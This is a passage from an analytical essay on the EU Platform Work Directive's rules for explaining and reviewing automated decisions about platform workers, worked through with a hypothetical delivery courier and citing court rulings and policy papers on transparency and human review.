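The article doesn't specify whether the worker or the platform chooses between an oral and a written explanation. A phone call may be enough for a question about a detour, and it lets the worker ask follow-up questions, but she has no record if she disputes the decision later. Convention No. 193 avoids this problem by requiring written explanations, and national laws could do the same.

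She must also have access to a contact person to "discuss and to clarify the facts, circumstances and reasons" behind the decision. Recital 49 of the European Union's Directive specifies a human contact, so a chatbot is not enough. The platform must ensure that this person has the competence, training and authority to do the job. Since the job is to explain decisions, that authority probably doesn't include the power to reverse them. It must include access to her file, because a help-desk employee who can see only the message sent to the worker cannot clarify the decision.

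The duty to send written reasons covers closed accounts, refused payments, restrictions, suspensions, decisions on someone's contractual status, decisions "with similar effects" and any other decision affecting "the essential aspects" of the relationship. There is no minimum sum, so the platform must give written reasons if it refused to pay the courier's missing €12 in event (d).

"Essential aspects" could also cover event (b), the cut in her pay per order. A 2019 EU directive on transparent working conditions uses the same phrase for the matters that employers must set out for employees in writing, including pay. It also requires employers to tell employees about changes by the day they take effect. So she has a good argument that lowering her rate from €4.50 to €4.35 requires written reasons, and a weaker one if the software only priced a single order at €4.35. Her later booking slot is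 more doubtful, because her contract promises no particular hours.

The deadline allows the platform to give its reasons at the same time as the decision, so a worker may get no chance to correct a mistake before she loses work. The platform also has to send the statement somewhere she can read it. If it posts the statement in the app and closes her account, she may never see it.

A useful statement has to cover why the platform made the decision as well as how. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what organisations should record about their decisions, distinguishes an explanation of how a decision came about from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. "Your fraud score passed 70" explains how the courier lost her account but doesn't justify closing it, because she could have a high score without having done anything wrong. *Record Sufficiency* points out that people cannot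 contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. A platform should therefore save the data and the version of the rule when it makes the decision, instead of trying to reconstruct them after a complaint.

### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 11(1) does not list what an explanation must contain. The best guidance so far is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerned a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

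The operator refused the customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It gave her no further information after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, decided that it had done enough.

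She challenged the City's decision in court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information. The court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score the company had sent her suggested very good credit, but she had lost the contract because of her actual profile.

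The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access to data, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of solely automated decisions. The ruling largely settles scholars' argument about whether the regulation contains such a right. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because it would not be concise and intelligible. The company must give the explanation however complex its system is.

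The Court suggested that, for a profile like this one, it could be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result, which is less than the expert wanted. But the company also had to explain why the real profile differed from the favourable score it had sent her.

The word "actually" creates a risk for any platform that uses template letters, because a clear account of how the software normally works does not satisfy the ruling if something else happened in the courier's case.

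The ruling interprets the GDPR and covers solely automated decisions, so it does not directly govern an employee's decision to close an account. However, the Directive adds to the GDPR's protections and also requires explanations to be transparent and intelligible, so a court would have little reason to accept a vaguer explanation under Article 11 than under the GDPR.

### Facts she can check

More detailed proposals come from outside the courts. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) recommends reasons that are specific to the worker. For instance, the platform should tell a courier how many deliveries it expected on a given date and how many she made, not just that she is slow. It should also state which data decided the outcome, where the data came from and what change would have produced a different result. If an employee was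 involved, the platform should describe what that person did, when, and using what information.

Convention No. 193 does not specify what its written explanation must contain. De Stefano argues that it should cover the main reasons and the factors that materially influenced the decision, such as acceptance rates, cancellations, location, customer complaints or fraud indicators. If a driver suddenly receives fewer trips, the explanation should identify which of these factors mattered.

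Privacy International's recommendations would help the courier whose face check failed in event (e). The platform would have to tell her how closely her new photo matched the one on file, how close a match it required and how well her earlier photos had matched. If the figures were 71%, 80% and about 95%, she could reasonably suspect bad lighting and ask to prove her identity another way. Privacy International also wants platforms to disclose how common a problem is. If hundreds of other couriers failed the check on the same evening, the software is probably at fault.

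### Three statements about one closed account

Suppose the platform closes the courier's account on 31 March (event (f)), after a fraud score has led an investigator to look at her case. The shortest statement it might send is this:

> We have closed your account for violation of platform rules.

She cannot tell whether the platform suspects her of stealing food, sharing her account or insulting a customer. Real notices have been almost as uninformative. According to WageIndicator, Uber's notices to the drivers in the Amsterdam deactivation case gave fraud in breach of its terms as the reason. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on why challenges to automated decisions fail, gives the example of an applicant who is told only that she has an "insufficient credit history". The applicant cannot check this reason or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

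A partial statement has the same defect:

> We have closed your account because customers reported missing orders in March and our system detected suspicious location data.

She now knows the accusation, but she delivered 240 orders in four weeks, and without dates she can do little more than insist that she delivered them all.

A full statement would look more like this:

> We have closed your account under section 4.2 of the courier terms, which forbids marking an order as delivered without handing it over. Customers reported missing orders on 6, 14 and 21 March. On six orders, your phone was more than 200 metres from the customer's address when you marked the order as delivered. You also signed in from a second phone on 12 March. We attach the order numbers, times and locations. These facts gave you a fraud score of 78. We investigate scores of 70 or more. With one fewer customer report,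 your score would have been 68. On 30 March an investigator read the records and concluded that you had kept the three missing orders. We would have kept your account open if photos or messages had shown that you delivered them.

An attachment would show how the platform calculated the score:

| Factor | Number | Points each | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reports of missing orders | 3 | 10 | 30 |
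| Orders marked as delivered far from the address | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-in from a second phone | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | | 78 |

With this statement, she can look for evidence. If she broke her phone on 12 March and has the receipt for a new one, she can argue for removing 12 points, which would bring her score down to 66. If the customer on 14 March lives in a large housing estate where the map puts the address at the front gate, one of the location points is unfair too. She may still have a photo of the bag outside that customer's door.

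A corrected score may not save her account, though, because the investigator has now read three reports of missing food. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a paper on explanations that describe what would have changed a result, notes that when a person has the final say, the worker also needs to understand how that person used the software's recommendation. The sentence about photos and messages may therefore be the most useful part of the statement, since it concerns the investigator's decision and not just the score.

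The law probably does not require all of this detail. A statement without the rule, the events and the data would hardly explain the "reasons" for the closure, so the second statement above should fail. The case for requiring the exact points is weaker. Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the relative importance of the main factors, but Privacy International accepts that platforms could do this in their general information by rating each factor high, medium or low. A platform that used such ratings here would still give the courier most of what she needs.

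Some research also supports putting the facts first. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish between helping people get a better result next time and helping them show that a decision was wrong. Telling the courier that one fewer report would have kept her below the threshold is useful for the first purpose, but it does not show that any report was false. They argue that wrong data about a person can be grounds for reversal if the correct data would have changed the decision. Evidence that the system never considered, such as the courier's photo, can also be grounds.

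### Whether reasons help people cheat

Platforms object that dishonest couriers also read these statements. A thief who received the full version would learn to stay within 200 metres of the address, and roughly how many missing orders would trigger an investigation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts the general point, noting that explanations of what would have changed a result are the closest to what a rejected applicant can use, but also the most useful to anyone who wants to game the model.

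This is a good reason to withhold some thresholds, but not to withhold the facts. The platform could tell the courier that her phone was 640 metres from the address at 20:05 on 14 March without telling her that it investigates anything above 200 metres. She could dispute the distance just as well without knowing the threshold. A courier who stole the food would learn little from the distance, because they would already know where the food went. The platform could also leave out the sentence about one fewer report and keep the one about photos, which is more helpful to a courier who delivered the food than to one who stole it.

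The courier has to know which order a customer's complaint concerns, and this may let her work out who made it. The platform can withhold the customer's name and exact words, but if it also withholds the date, she again has to guess which of 240 orders it was.

Article 11 contains no exception for fraud investigations. In a GDPR case in Amsterdam, Uber argued that disclosure would let people get around its anti-fraud processes and help its competitors, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, holding that the exception Uber relied on limits a person's right to a copy of her data, not her right to information about automated decisions.

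### Who decides what is secret

Eurofound summarises the Amsterdam ruling as a general rule that companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. The Court of Justice was more cautious in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It accepted that trade secrets and other people's data can limit an explanation, but the company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow an Austrian statute that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

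The Directive has a similar mechanism for disputes that reach a court. Under Article 21, national courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence and must have effective ways to protect it. A judge might, for example, let the courier's lawyer or an independent expert examine the scoring formula without giving the courier a copy.

This handles secrecy fairly well in a lawsuit but rather badly in an ordinary complaint. A platform can call something a trade secret in one sentence, while the courier needs a regulator or a judge to test the claim. The Austrian customer won a final order in 2019 and was still waiting for a proper explanation more than five years later.

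In most cases, however, the platform does not need to reveal anything secret. The courier's delivery times, her phone's location and the rule she allegedly broke are of little use to a competitor. The formula that combines thousands of such records may be valuable, but the Court of Justice has held that a formula alone is not an adequate explanation. A courier who asks about three missing orders is not asking for the platform's fraud model, so the model's confidentiality does not justify refusing to discuss them.

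### Models too complex to explain

The objection that some systems are too complex to explain is harder to answer. The courier's points table is easy to read, but a platform might use a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of inputs in ways its own engineers cannot follow. The platform would then have to explain a score using a second program that approximates the model.

LIME, a common method of this kind, makes small changes to the courier's data, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might suggest that customer reports raised her score most. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) lists two problems with such methods. Tiny changes in the data can produce very different explanations even when the model's prediction stays the same. And a person who challenges the explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, since a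 different system built it using different logic.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a more general limit in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision itself revealed. They showed that several popular kinds of explanation are not informative when there is no restriction on the model's complexity, but are informative when the model is simple enough, such as a decision tree with only a few levels or a function whose output cannot change abruptly.

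Suppose the platform tells the courier that one fewer report would have lowered her score from 78 to 68. With the points table, she can work out that two fewer would have lowered it to 58. With an unrestricted model, two fewer reports might have given her a score of 90. The statement about one report would still be true, but she could not safely infer anything from it about the next case.

A platform can therefore give the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, about how different data would have changed the result, even if its model is complex. It can correct the courier's data, rerun the model it used and report the new score, without any approximation. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people limited access to the model so that they can try out corrected data themselves. This test would show the courier whether her second phone mattered, but not why the model treats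 second phones as suspicious.

Freiesleben and colleagues also suggest a way to expose doubtful scores without explaining the model. Developers can usually train many versions of a model that perform about equally well and differ only in minor technical choices. Suppose a platform trained 100 versions of its fraud model, and 70 flagged the courier while 30 did not. If her data are correct and nobody has a reason to prefer one version, the chance that a randomly chosen version misclassifies her data is at least about 30%. She would then have a strong argument that the platform should not rely on the score.

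The Directive itself provides the best answer for account closures. It requires a human to take the decision, so the written reasons should be that person's. The investigator can explain why three reports and six locations were convincing even if nobody can explain why the model picked out the worker's account. If the investigator can give no reason except the model's score, then the investigator has not really made the decision.

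That answer is not available for prices and booking slots, which software can set without any human involvement, so the platform may have to choose a simpler model for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of a mistake that people could see because they could read the model directly. The model, which predicted deaths from pneumonia, had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. An opaque model would have applied the same rule to the next patient without anyone noticing.

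A simpler model may catch less fraud or predict demand less accurately. Privacy International would allow platforms to use factors that are hard to describe if they admit it, explain how they built and audited the tool, and perhaps publish examples of similar inputs with different results. These disclosures could help a union or regulator assess the system, but they would not tell the courier why her own slot had moved. De Stefano is firmer, arguing that a system too opaque to explain is also impossible to control, audit or correct. It seems reasonable to expect a platform to give up a little accuracy so that it can explain decisions about someone's pay and hours.

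## The request, the review and the substantiated reply

The courier can ask the platform to review a decision, whether or not she has found out why the platform made it. Article 11(2) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive then gives the platform two weeks to send her a reasoned written reply. Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct any decision that infringed her rights, but the deadline for correcting it can pass before she asks for a review.

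### Who can ask, and about what

The courier can ask for a review of any decision that Article 11(1) requires the platform to explain, from a pay cut to a closed account, and she doesn't have to give a reason. In the 2021 proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, workers could ask only if the explanation did not satisfy them or they believed the decision infringed their rights. The final article drops this condition, although recital 49 of the EU Directive still mentions both grounds. A platform therefore can't refuse a review because it considers its explanation good enough. The courier can probably also ask for a review without first getting an explanation.

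The article sets no deadline for a worker to request a review. If she discovers in December that the platform underpaid her in March, she can still request one, but the platform may have deleted the location records by then. A national law could reasonably set a one-year limit and require platforms to keep the records for that long.

A worker whose account the platform has closed should still be able to request a review. The platform might object that she no longer performs platform work, but the article expressly covers decisions to close accounts. The more serious problem is practical, because she can't reach the request form if it is only in the app. The statement of reasons should therefore include an address that works without an account.

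A representative, such as a union, can ask for a review on the worker's behalf where national law or practice allows it. The 2021 proposal mentioned only the worker. The platform must send its reply to her even if the union made the request, so a national law might also give the union a copy. Wray notes that if a subcontractor employs her, the company running the software would have to carry out the review, although she has no contract with it.

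### One week or two

The Commission proposed a one-week deadline, which member states could have extended to two weeks for small and medium-sized firms. The final limit is two weeks for every platform, but the reply must also come "without undue delay", so a platform shouldn't take the full two weeks over a simple payment error.

Malta put the shorter deadline into law before the EU had agreed on the Directive. The Government of Malta's *Digital Platform Delivery Wages Council Wage Regulation Order, 2022* (2022) followed a national debate about platform work, whose problems were particularly acute in deliveries, according to the law firm Mamo TCV. Under guidance from DIER, Malta's department for employment relations, employers have one week from the request to reply, or two weeks if they are small or medium-sized. As in the Commission's proposal, the worker can request a review if the explanation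 does not satisfy her.

An extra week costs the courier about €270 if her account is closed. Platforms can fairly argue that cases of suspected fraud can need the week, because a reviewer may have to hear from a restaurant or a customer and will probably uphold the decision if time runs out. That argument does not apply to a missing payment, which the platform can check in its own records. The exception for smaller firms is harder to defend. They have fewer staff, but they also receive fewer requests, and the courier loses the same income whatever the platform's size.

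The Directive lets member states keep rules that are better for workers, so Malta can keep its one-week deadline. The Directive is also not a valid ground for lowering the general level of protection that platform workers already have, so Malta would have trouble using it to justify doubling the deadline.

### A correction due before the reply

Suppose the platform closes the courier's account on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The reply is due by 24 March. But if the closure infringed her rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision", so by 15 March. The deadline for correcting the decision would fall nine days before the deadline for replying to her. If she had waited until 16 March to ask, the correction would already have been overdue.

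This looks like a drafting accident. The 2021 proposal required platforms to rectify decisions "without delay" but set no fixed deadline. Recital 49 still has none, so the negotiators seem to have added the two-week limit to the article without checking how it fitted the rest of the procedure.

Wray reads the words literally and counts the two weeks from the original decision. This reading has some merit, because the duty to correct a decision does not depend on a request. A platform that wrongly closes an account should try to find the mistake itself, and two weeks is a realistic time for that. Two weeks is much less realistic for finding one wrong price among millions.

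The literal reading also gives platforms a bad argument for offering the courier money instead of her account. A platform might claim that it can no longer rectify the closure after 15 March. But reopening an account is as easy on 24 March as on 15 March, so a platform that misses the deadline still has a duty to do it.

A court could instead take "the decision" to mean the platform's decision on her request. The deadlines would then follow in a sensible order, but "decision" would have two meanings in the same sentence, which uses "that decision" for the original one.

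National laws could settle the matter, but most governments have not yet passed theirs. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, Stawiska (2026) counted four states, up from the three that Simet and Bacciarelli had found the day before the deadline. One of the four is Estonia, whose bill gave platforms 14 days from the discovery of an infringement, no matter when it was discovered. The table compares the possible rules, with the courier's €1,080 spread evenly over 28 days.

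| Correction due | Latest date | Days without an account | Lost earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the closure (Directive, read literally) | 15 March | 14 | €540 |
| With a reply due in one week | 17 March | 16 | €617 |
| With a reply due in two weeks | 24 March | 23 | €887 |
| Two weeks after discovery on 24 March (Estonia's bill) | 7 April | 37 | €1,427 |

The last row is a worst case, since Estonia's bill also required platforms to correct the decision at the first opportunity. But a state that only moves the starting date may give workers less than the Directive requires. A better law would keep the original two weeks for mistakes that the platform knew about, or should have noticed, in that time. For other mistakes, the correction would be due with the reply at the latest, because a platform that admits on 24 March that it should not have closed an account rarely has a good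 reason to keep it closed until April.

### What a substantiated reply contains

The 2021 proposal required a "substantiated reply". The final text asks for one that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", in a document that may be electronic. It does not list the contents, but the courier can check and dispute a reply properly only if it has these parts:

- an answer to each point she raised;
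- the evidence that the reviewer examined, including anything she sent;
- the rule that the reviewer applied;
- the outcome, and when it will take effect;
- who made the decision;
- where she can take the dispute next, and by what date.

The first four follow fairly easily from the words "precise" and "substantiated". The last two do not, so national laws should add them. Platforms may be reluctant to name reviewers because an angry courier could threaten them. Giving a job title and a reference number instead would protect the reviewer and still let a court find out who decided.

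In event (d), suppose the courier writes on 12 May about a €12 delivery on 6 May. She explains that she left the food at the customer's door at 19:52, that her phone had no signal and that she never cancelled the order. She attaches a photo. A bare reply might look like this:

> We have carefully reviewed your request. Our original decision was correct and no payment is due.

She cannot tell whether anyone opened the photo. An adequate reply would deal with what she wrote:

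> You asked us to review our refusal to pay €12 for an order on 6 May. We examined your photo, the order record and your phone's location. Your photo shows the bag at the customer's door at 19:52. Your phone's location record stops at 19:40, so you are right that it had no signal. You are also right that you did not cancel the order. Our software cancelled it at 19:55, after 15 minutes without a signal. Under section 6.1 of the courier terms, we pay for every order that a courier delivers. We have therefore reversed the decision and will pay you €12 on 22 May. A payments supervisor made this decision (reference 5127). If you disagree, you can complain to the labour inspectorate by 30 June.

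If the photo had shown a different building, the platform could have refused to pay, but its reply would still have had to explain why and include the same six parts. Only repeating its first statement of reasons would not have answered her request.

A reply like this might take an employee 15 minutes, so some platforms would find it cheaper to pay the €12 without looking into it. The courier would get her money, but nobody would find out why the software had cancelled the order.

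### Correcting the decision and the system

Suppose the 15-minute rule wrongly cancels one order in 5,000. A platform with 10,000 couriers, each delivering 240 orders every four weeks, would fail to pay for 480 deliveries in that period. If couriers asked for a review of one in twenty of these, the platform would correct 24 and keep the money for the other 456.

Article 11(3) should prevent this. When a decision has infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the system or ceasing to use it if appropriate. Compensating the courier does not remove this duty. Since the duty to correct decisions applies even without a request, a platform that discovers the fault should also find and pay for the other 456 deliveries. The courier cannot check that the platform has done so, but it could at least tell her in its reply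 what it has changed.

These duties apply only if a decision infringes rights, such as the examples Recital 49 gives: labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection. Refusing to pay €12 that the contract promises should qualify, as should closing an account without a human making the decision.

Compensation is due only where a platform cannot rectify a decision. A platform that reopens the courier's account on 24 March still cannot give back the 23 days, so it makes more sense to treat those days as the part it cannot rectify, though the platform might argue that reopening the account means it owes her nothing. Article 18 supports compensating her for them, because it gives workers a separate right to "adequate compensation for the damage sustained". She might be owed less than €887 if she earned money on another platform in the meantime.

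### Review on request or automatic review

The main argument for reviewing decisions only on request is that it keeps the work manageable. The worker's request also brings in facts that the platform does not have. In the €12 case, the photo was on the courier's phone, so a second employee reading the same file would have learned nothing new.

But a worker can't ask about a decision she hasn't noticed, and the freelancers Wang describes may never notice theirs. Small losses are also hardly worth a request. The courier earns €10.80 an hour, so spending half an hour writing about an unpaid €4.50 order costs her more than she could recover. Other workers may fear the platform's reaction or struggle to write in the local language. Rights that depend on someone asking can go unused. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management* (2023) reports that, as far as its author knew, neither Malta's labour authority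 nor workers' representatives had yet used their right to information about automated systems.

A platform could have a person review all refused payments and closed or suspended accounts without waiting for a request, and review other decisions on request. With 200 such refusals, closures and suspensions every four weeks, at an hour each, it would need little more than one full-time reviewer. To avoid a pointless second look at the same file, the platform could send the courier its reasons, give her a few days to respond, and then carry out the review unless she declined it. She should still be able to ask for another review if she finds new evidence. Otherwise, platforms could do a quick first review and use it to dismiss later complaints.

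### Pay and access during the review

The Directive does not suspend a decision while the platform reviews it, so the courier may spend two weeks without work because of a mistake. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. But if every request for review reopened the account, a courier who had threatened a customer could keep making deliveries for another two weeks.

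Platforms could keep such accounts closed but continue to pay the couriers during the review. Suppose a platform closes the accounts of 100 couriers like her, takes two weeks over each review and finds that 45 of the closures were wrong. Without interim pay, those 45 couriers lose €540 each, or €24,300 in total. With interim pay, the platform spends €54,000, of which €29,700 goes to couriers whose accounts stay closed, and it may never recover that money. But it would also have a good reason to review faster, because finishing each review in four days would reduce the total cost to about €15,400.

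The platform can easily keep paying the courier the old €4.50 per order while it reviews her pay cut, and deduct about €18 later if the cut stands. Giving her back her early booking slot is harder because another courier would have to move. If the platform has closed her account, a reasonable default would be to let her keep working during the review unless it has specific evidence of danger or theft. If that evidence turned out to be wrong, the platform would pay her for the days she lost.

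### One pricing change, thousands of couriers

When a platform changes its pricing formula, couriers may want to ask for a review together. Article 11(2) lets representatives act for workers but, unlike Article 19 on legal proceedings, does not mention acting for several people at once, though it does not rule this out. Recital 61 supports group claims because cost or fear of reprisals may stop people from acting alone, and both reasons apply equally to a request for review.

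An average can hide an individual's loss. Suppose a new formula pays 6,000 couriers 10 cents more per order and 4,000 couriers 15 cents less. If they all deliver the same number of orders, average pay does not change. The platform could truthfully tell the group this even though the courier earns €36 less every four weeks. Its reply should therefore give each courier her own figures from before and after the change.

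The 6,000 couriers who gained may not want the old formula back. The 2021 proposal let representatives act for several people in legal proceedings only with those people's approval. A national law could require the same approval for group requests, so that a union would speak only for couriers who had agreed.

### Who has to prove what

The Directive has no general rule on who must prove the facts in a review. This matters when the evidence is incomplete, for example if the courier has no photo and her phone's location record has a gap. The platform keeps the records and wrote the rules, which are good reasons to make it prove its case. But it cannot know what happened at the customer's door, and a dishonest courier could claim payment whenever her phone lost its signal.

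The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's approach in the deactivation case would be fair here too. The courier would give a specific account of what happened, and the platform would lose if it could not rebut her account or had failed to keep the relevant records. Wrongly believing her would cost the platform only €12, and if she made similar claims every week, it could use that pattern as evidence.

### Protection from retaliation

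A courier may decide not to dispute €12 because she doesn't want to annoy the company that gives her work. Article 22 requires states to protect workers from adverse treatment after a complaint, and Article 23 requires them to prohibit platforms from ending a contract, or doing something equivalent, because a worker used her rights. Under Recital 66, suspending an account is equivalent. If the platform closes her account two days after she asks for a review, she can demand written grounds. In court, she has to establish facts that suggest retaliation, such as the timing, and the platform then has to prove that it had another reason. States need not shift the burden of proof in this way where the court investigates the facts itself.

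Less obvious retaliation is harder to prove. Suppose the courier's weekly orders fall from 60 to 45 after her request. Article 22 covers the drop if the request caused it, but the special rule on proof applies only to dismissals and their equivalents. National laws could extend that rule to any sudden loss of work. Platforms may fear that couriers who expect to lose their accounts will request a review just to protect themselves, but a platform with dated evidence of earlier misconduct could rebut a claim of retaliation fairly easily.

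Software can also penalise a worker for complaining, even if nobody intends it to. If a courier's risk score rises each time she contacts support, every request for a review makes her look more suspicious. Platforms should therefore keep these requests out of the data they use for scoring.

### Courts and outside bodies

Even in a careful review, the platform is judging its own decision. Article 18 therefore requires states to give workers access to "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution", even after their contracts have ended. The 2021 proposal did not include the word "timely". States could use a labour inspectorate or an arbitration body as well as the courts, which would help with small claims, since few people would sue over €12. Unions can also bring or support cases under Article 19. Data protection authorities can fine platforms that break Article 11's data protection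 rules, but these fines do not compensate the courier.

States will have to decide whether a worker must finish the platform's review before taking the dispute elsewhere. Requiring this would resolve many simple mistakes cheaply and leave a written record of the rest. It would also make the worker wait for a reply from a platform that may not want to hurry, while other deadlines are running.

Article 11(4) leaves national dismissal procedures as they are, which could include the deadline for challenging a dismissal. In Germany, an employee generally has three weeks from receiving written notice of dismissal to sue. If the courier were an employee there and received her notice on 1 March, she would have until 22 March, two days before the platform's reply was due. A national law could pause that deadline during the review. Otherwise, she might have to sue before learning whether the platform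 would reverse the dismissal.

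## What makes a review human

The platform must reply to the courier within two weeks, but it is less clear who must do the review. Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive is headed "Human review", yet its second paragraph requires only that "the digital labour platform" review the decision and reply in writing. A platform could argue that a second program may do the review, as long as the reply is precise and on time.

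### What fills the gap in Article 11

The heading is one reason to read the paragraph as requiring a human reviewer, and the negotiators kept the word "human" when they shortened the heading. Recital 48 of the EU Directive also refers to the GDPR's right to human intervention, but that right would help the courier only with decisions that are both solely automated and significant.

Article 10 of the Directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems and evaluate how individual decisions affect workers. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. *New Kid in Town* (Dalkilic, 2023) reports that the European Parliament's employment committee changed the article's title from human "monitoring"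 to human "oversight" and wanted people to correct decisions as well as review them.

Article 10(5), under which a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, also covers decisions to suspend or end the contract and "any other decision of equivalent detriment". In all, the Directive gives people four different jobs, with different powers:

| Person | Job | Express power to override | Express protection from dismissal |
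|---|---|---|---|
| Contact person, Article 11(1) | Explains decisions | No | No |
| Overseer, Article 10(2) | Oversees systems and evaluates their effects | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-maker, Article 10(5) | Decides whether to restrict or close an account | Follows from the job | No |
| Reviewer, Article 11(2) | Not described | No | No |

A platform could take advantage of these differences by giving full powers to a few overseers at headquarters, who evaluate the software every two years, and leaving complaints to a contractor's staff who cannot reverse anything. A court could hold that anyone who reviews an automated decision is overseeing it, so that Article 10(2) applies to them too. National laws could remove the doubt by giving every reviewer the overseers' powers and protection.

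Article 10(5) gives the courier a stronger argument when her account has been closed. A reviewer has to decide afresh whether the account should stay closed, so a program that assesses her new evidence and rejects it has in effect decided that she may not work. She can make this argument even though the platform might claim that an investigator closed the account and that the software which rejected her complaint merely left that decision in place.

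### When a person made the first decision

The Directive already requires a human to make every decision to close an account, so a platform may reasonably ask what a second person would add. That depends mostly on what the second person can see.

Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 couriers for fraud, and investigators spot the mistake in 60 of the cases. The other 40 couriers lose their accounts. Their files looked convincing to the investigators, so a reviewer who reads the same files might restore only four accounts, rather than the 24 expected if the reviewer also had a 60% chance of spotting each mistake. If the couriers send photos, receipts and messages, the reviewer knows things that the investigators did not, and could restore more accounts.

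A new reviewer also has less reason to defend the closure than the person who ordered it. A review can reveal whether the investigator really decided anything, because a reviewer who asks for the investigator's reasons may find none apart from the score. In the Amsterdam deactivation case, Uber failed to show that its staff had done much more than a symbolic check.

### "Appropriate human involvement" and the duty to corroborate

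Article 15(2) of Convention No. 193 requires states to ensure "appropriate human involvement" when platforms explain and review decisions. De Stefano reads this as requiring a meaningful human review, in which a person can assess the decision, consider the worker's account, examine the relevant facts and reverse the outcome if necessary. A looser reading could count an engineer who maintains the complaints software. Rerunning the automated decision with the same data, parameters and logic would not be a real review. In the dispute over the courier's €12, for example, the software would find the same 15 minutes without a phone signal and cancel the order again.

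De Stefano's reading suits the purpose of the article, but the wording also allows a weaker one. The article requires platforms to involve humans without stating that a person must look at each request. A government might therefore accept automated replies about small sums if staff checked a sample of them, though this would be much harder to defend when a worker's account has been closed.

California's SB 947 involves a person at an earlier stage. Before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker relying primarily on software output, someone must corroborate that output. According to the enacted text, reproduced by the legislation-tracking website GovBuddy, the employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

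The bill lets the human reviewer corroborate the decision with the data behind the output "or" with other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews, so the data alone can be enough. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner was idle for 95 minutes. A manager could confirm the recommendation just by checking the scanner log. A colleague could have told the manager that the conveyor belt had broken down. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", which would have made it harder to stop at the log.

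The rules on proof partly make up for this. Once a regulator shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. An employer with no record of what the manager checked would struggle to prove either.

SmarterArticles compares the new duty with Amazon's position in 2019. A lawyer for the company had written that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. When this drew criticism, Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process, which is weak evidence that they did. The same year, the researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions.

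### Conditions for a real review

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has published practical guidance on this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for those institutions and does not bind platforms, but much of it applies equally well to them. A reviewer of the courier's case needs at least five things:

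| Condition | What can go wrong without it | What the platform could record |
|---|---|---|
| Power to reverse | The reviewer agrees with the courier but can only pass on her message | A job description that includes overriding the software |
| Information beyond the system's output | The reviewer sees a fraud score of 78 and little else | The files and attachments that the reviewer opened |
| Time | The reviewer upholds decisions that would take long to check | The number of cases per shift |
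| Independence from the first decision | The investigator reviews their own closure | Who took each decision |
| No penalty for disagreeing | The reviewer upholds decisions to protect a bonus | How the platform sets pay and targets |

The Directive covers the first and last of these for overseers, and its requirement of "sufficient human resources" helps give them enough time. It does not expressly bar the person who made the first decision from reviewing it.

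A review can fail for lack of time even if the reviewer has every other advantage. If a disputed closure takes an hour to review, a reviewer can handle eight in an eight-hour shift. If the platform assigns 40, a reviewer who spends an hour on each of the five most worrying cases has about five minutes for each of the others. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload per shift and advises against giving reviewers other tasks at the same time.

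The EDPS also suggests that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, with a formal way to settle disagreements. To keep the checks independent, the second person should form a view before reading the first person's conclusion. A small platform may have only one qualified employee, so it might need to share reviewers with other platforms or pay an outside body.

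Penalties can be indirect. A platform that withholds a bonus from an employee who reverses too many closures has probably treated that employee adversely. Adverse treatment is harder to prove if the platform uses an outside firm and gives the next contract to a competitor whose staff reverse fewer. National laws could extend the protection to contractors.

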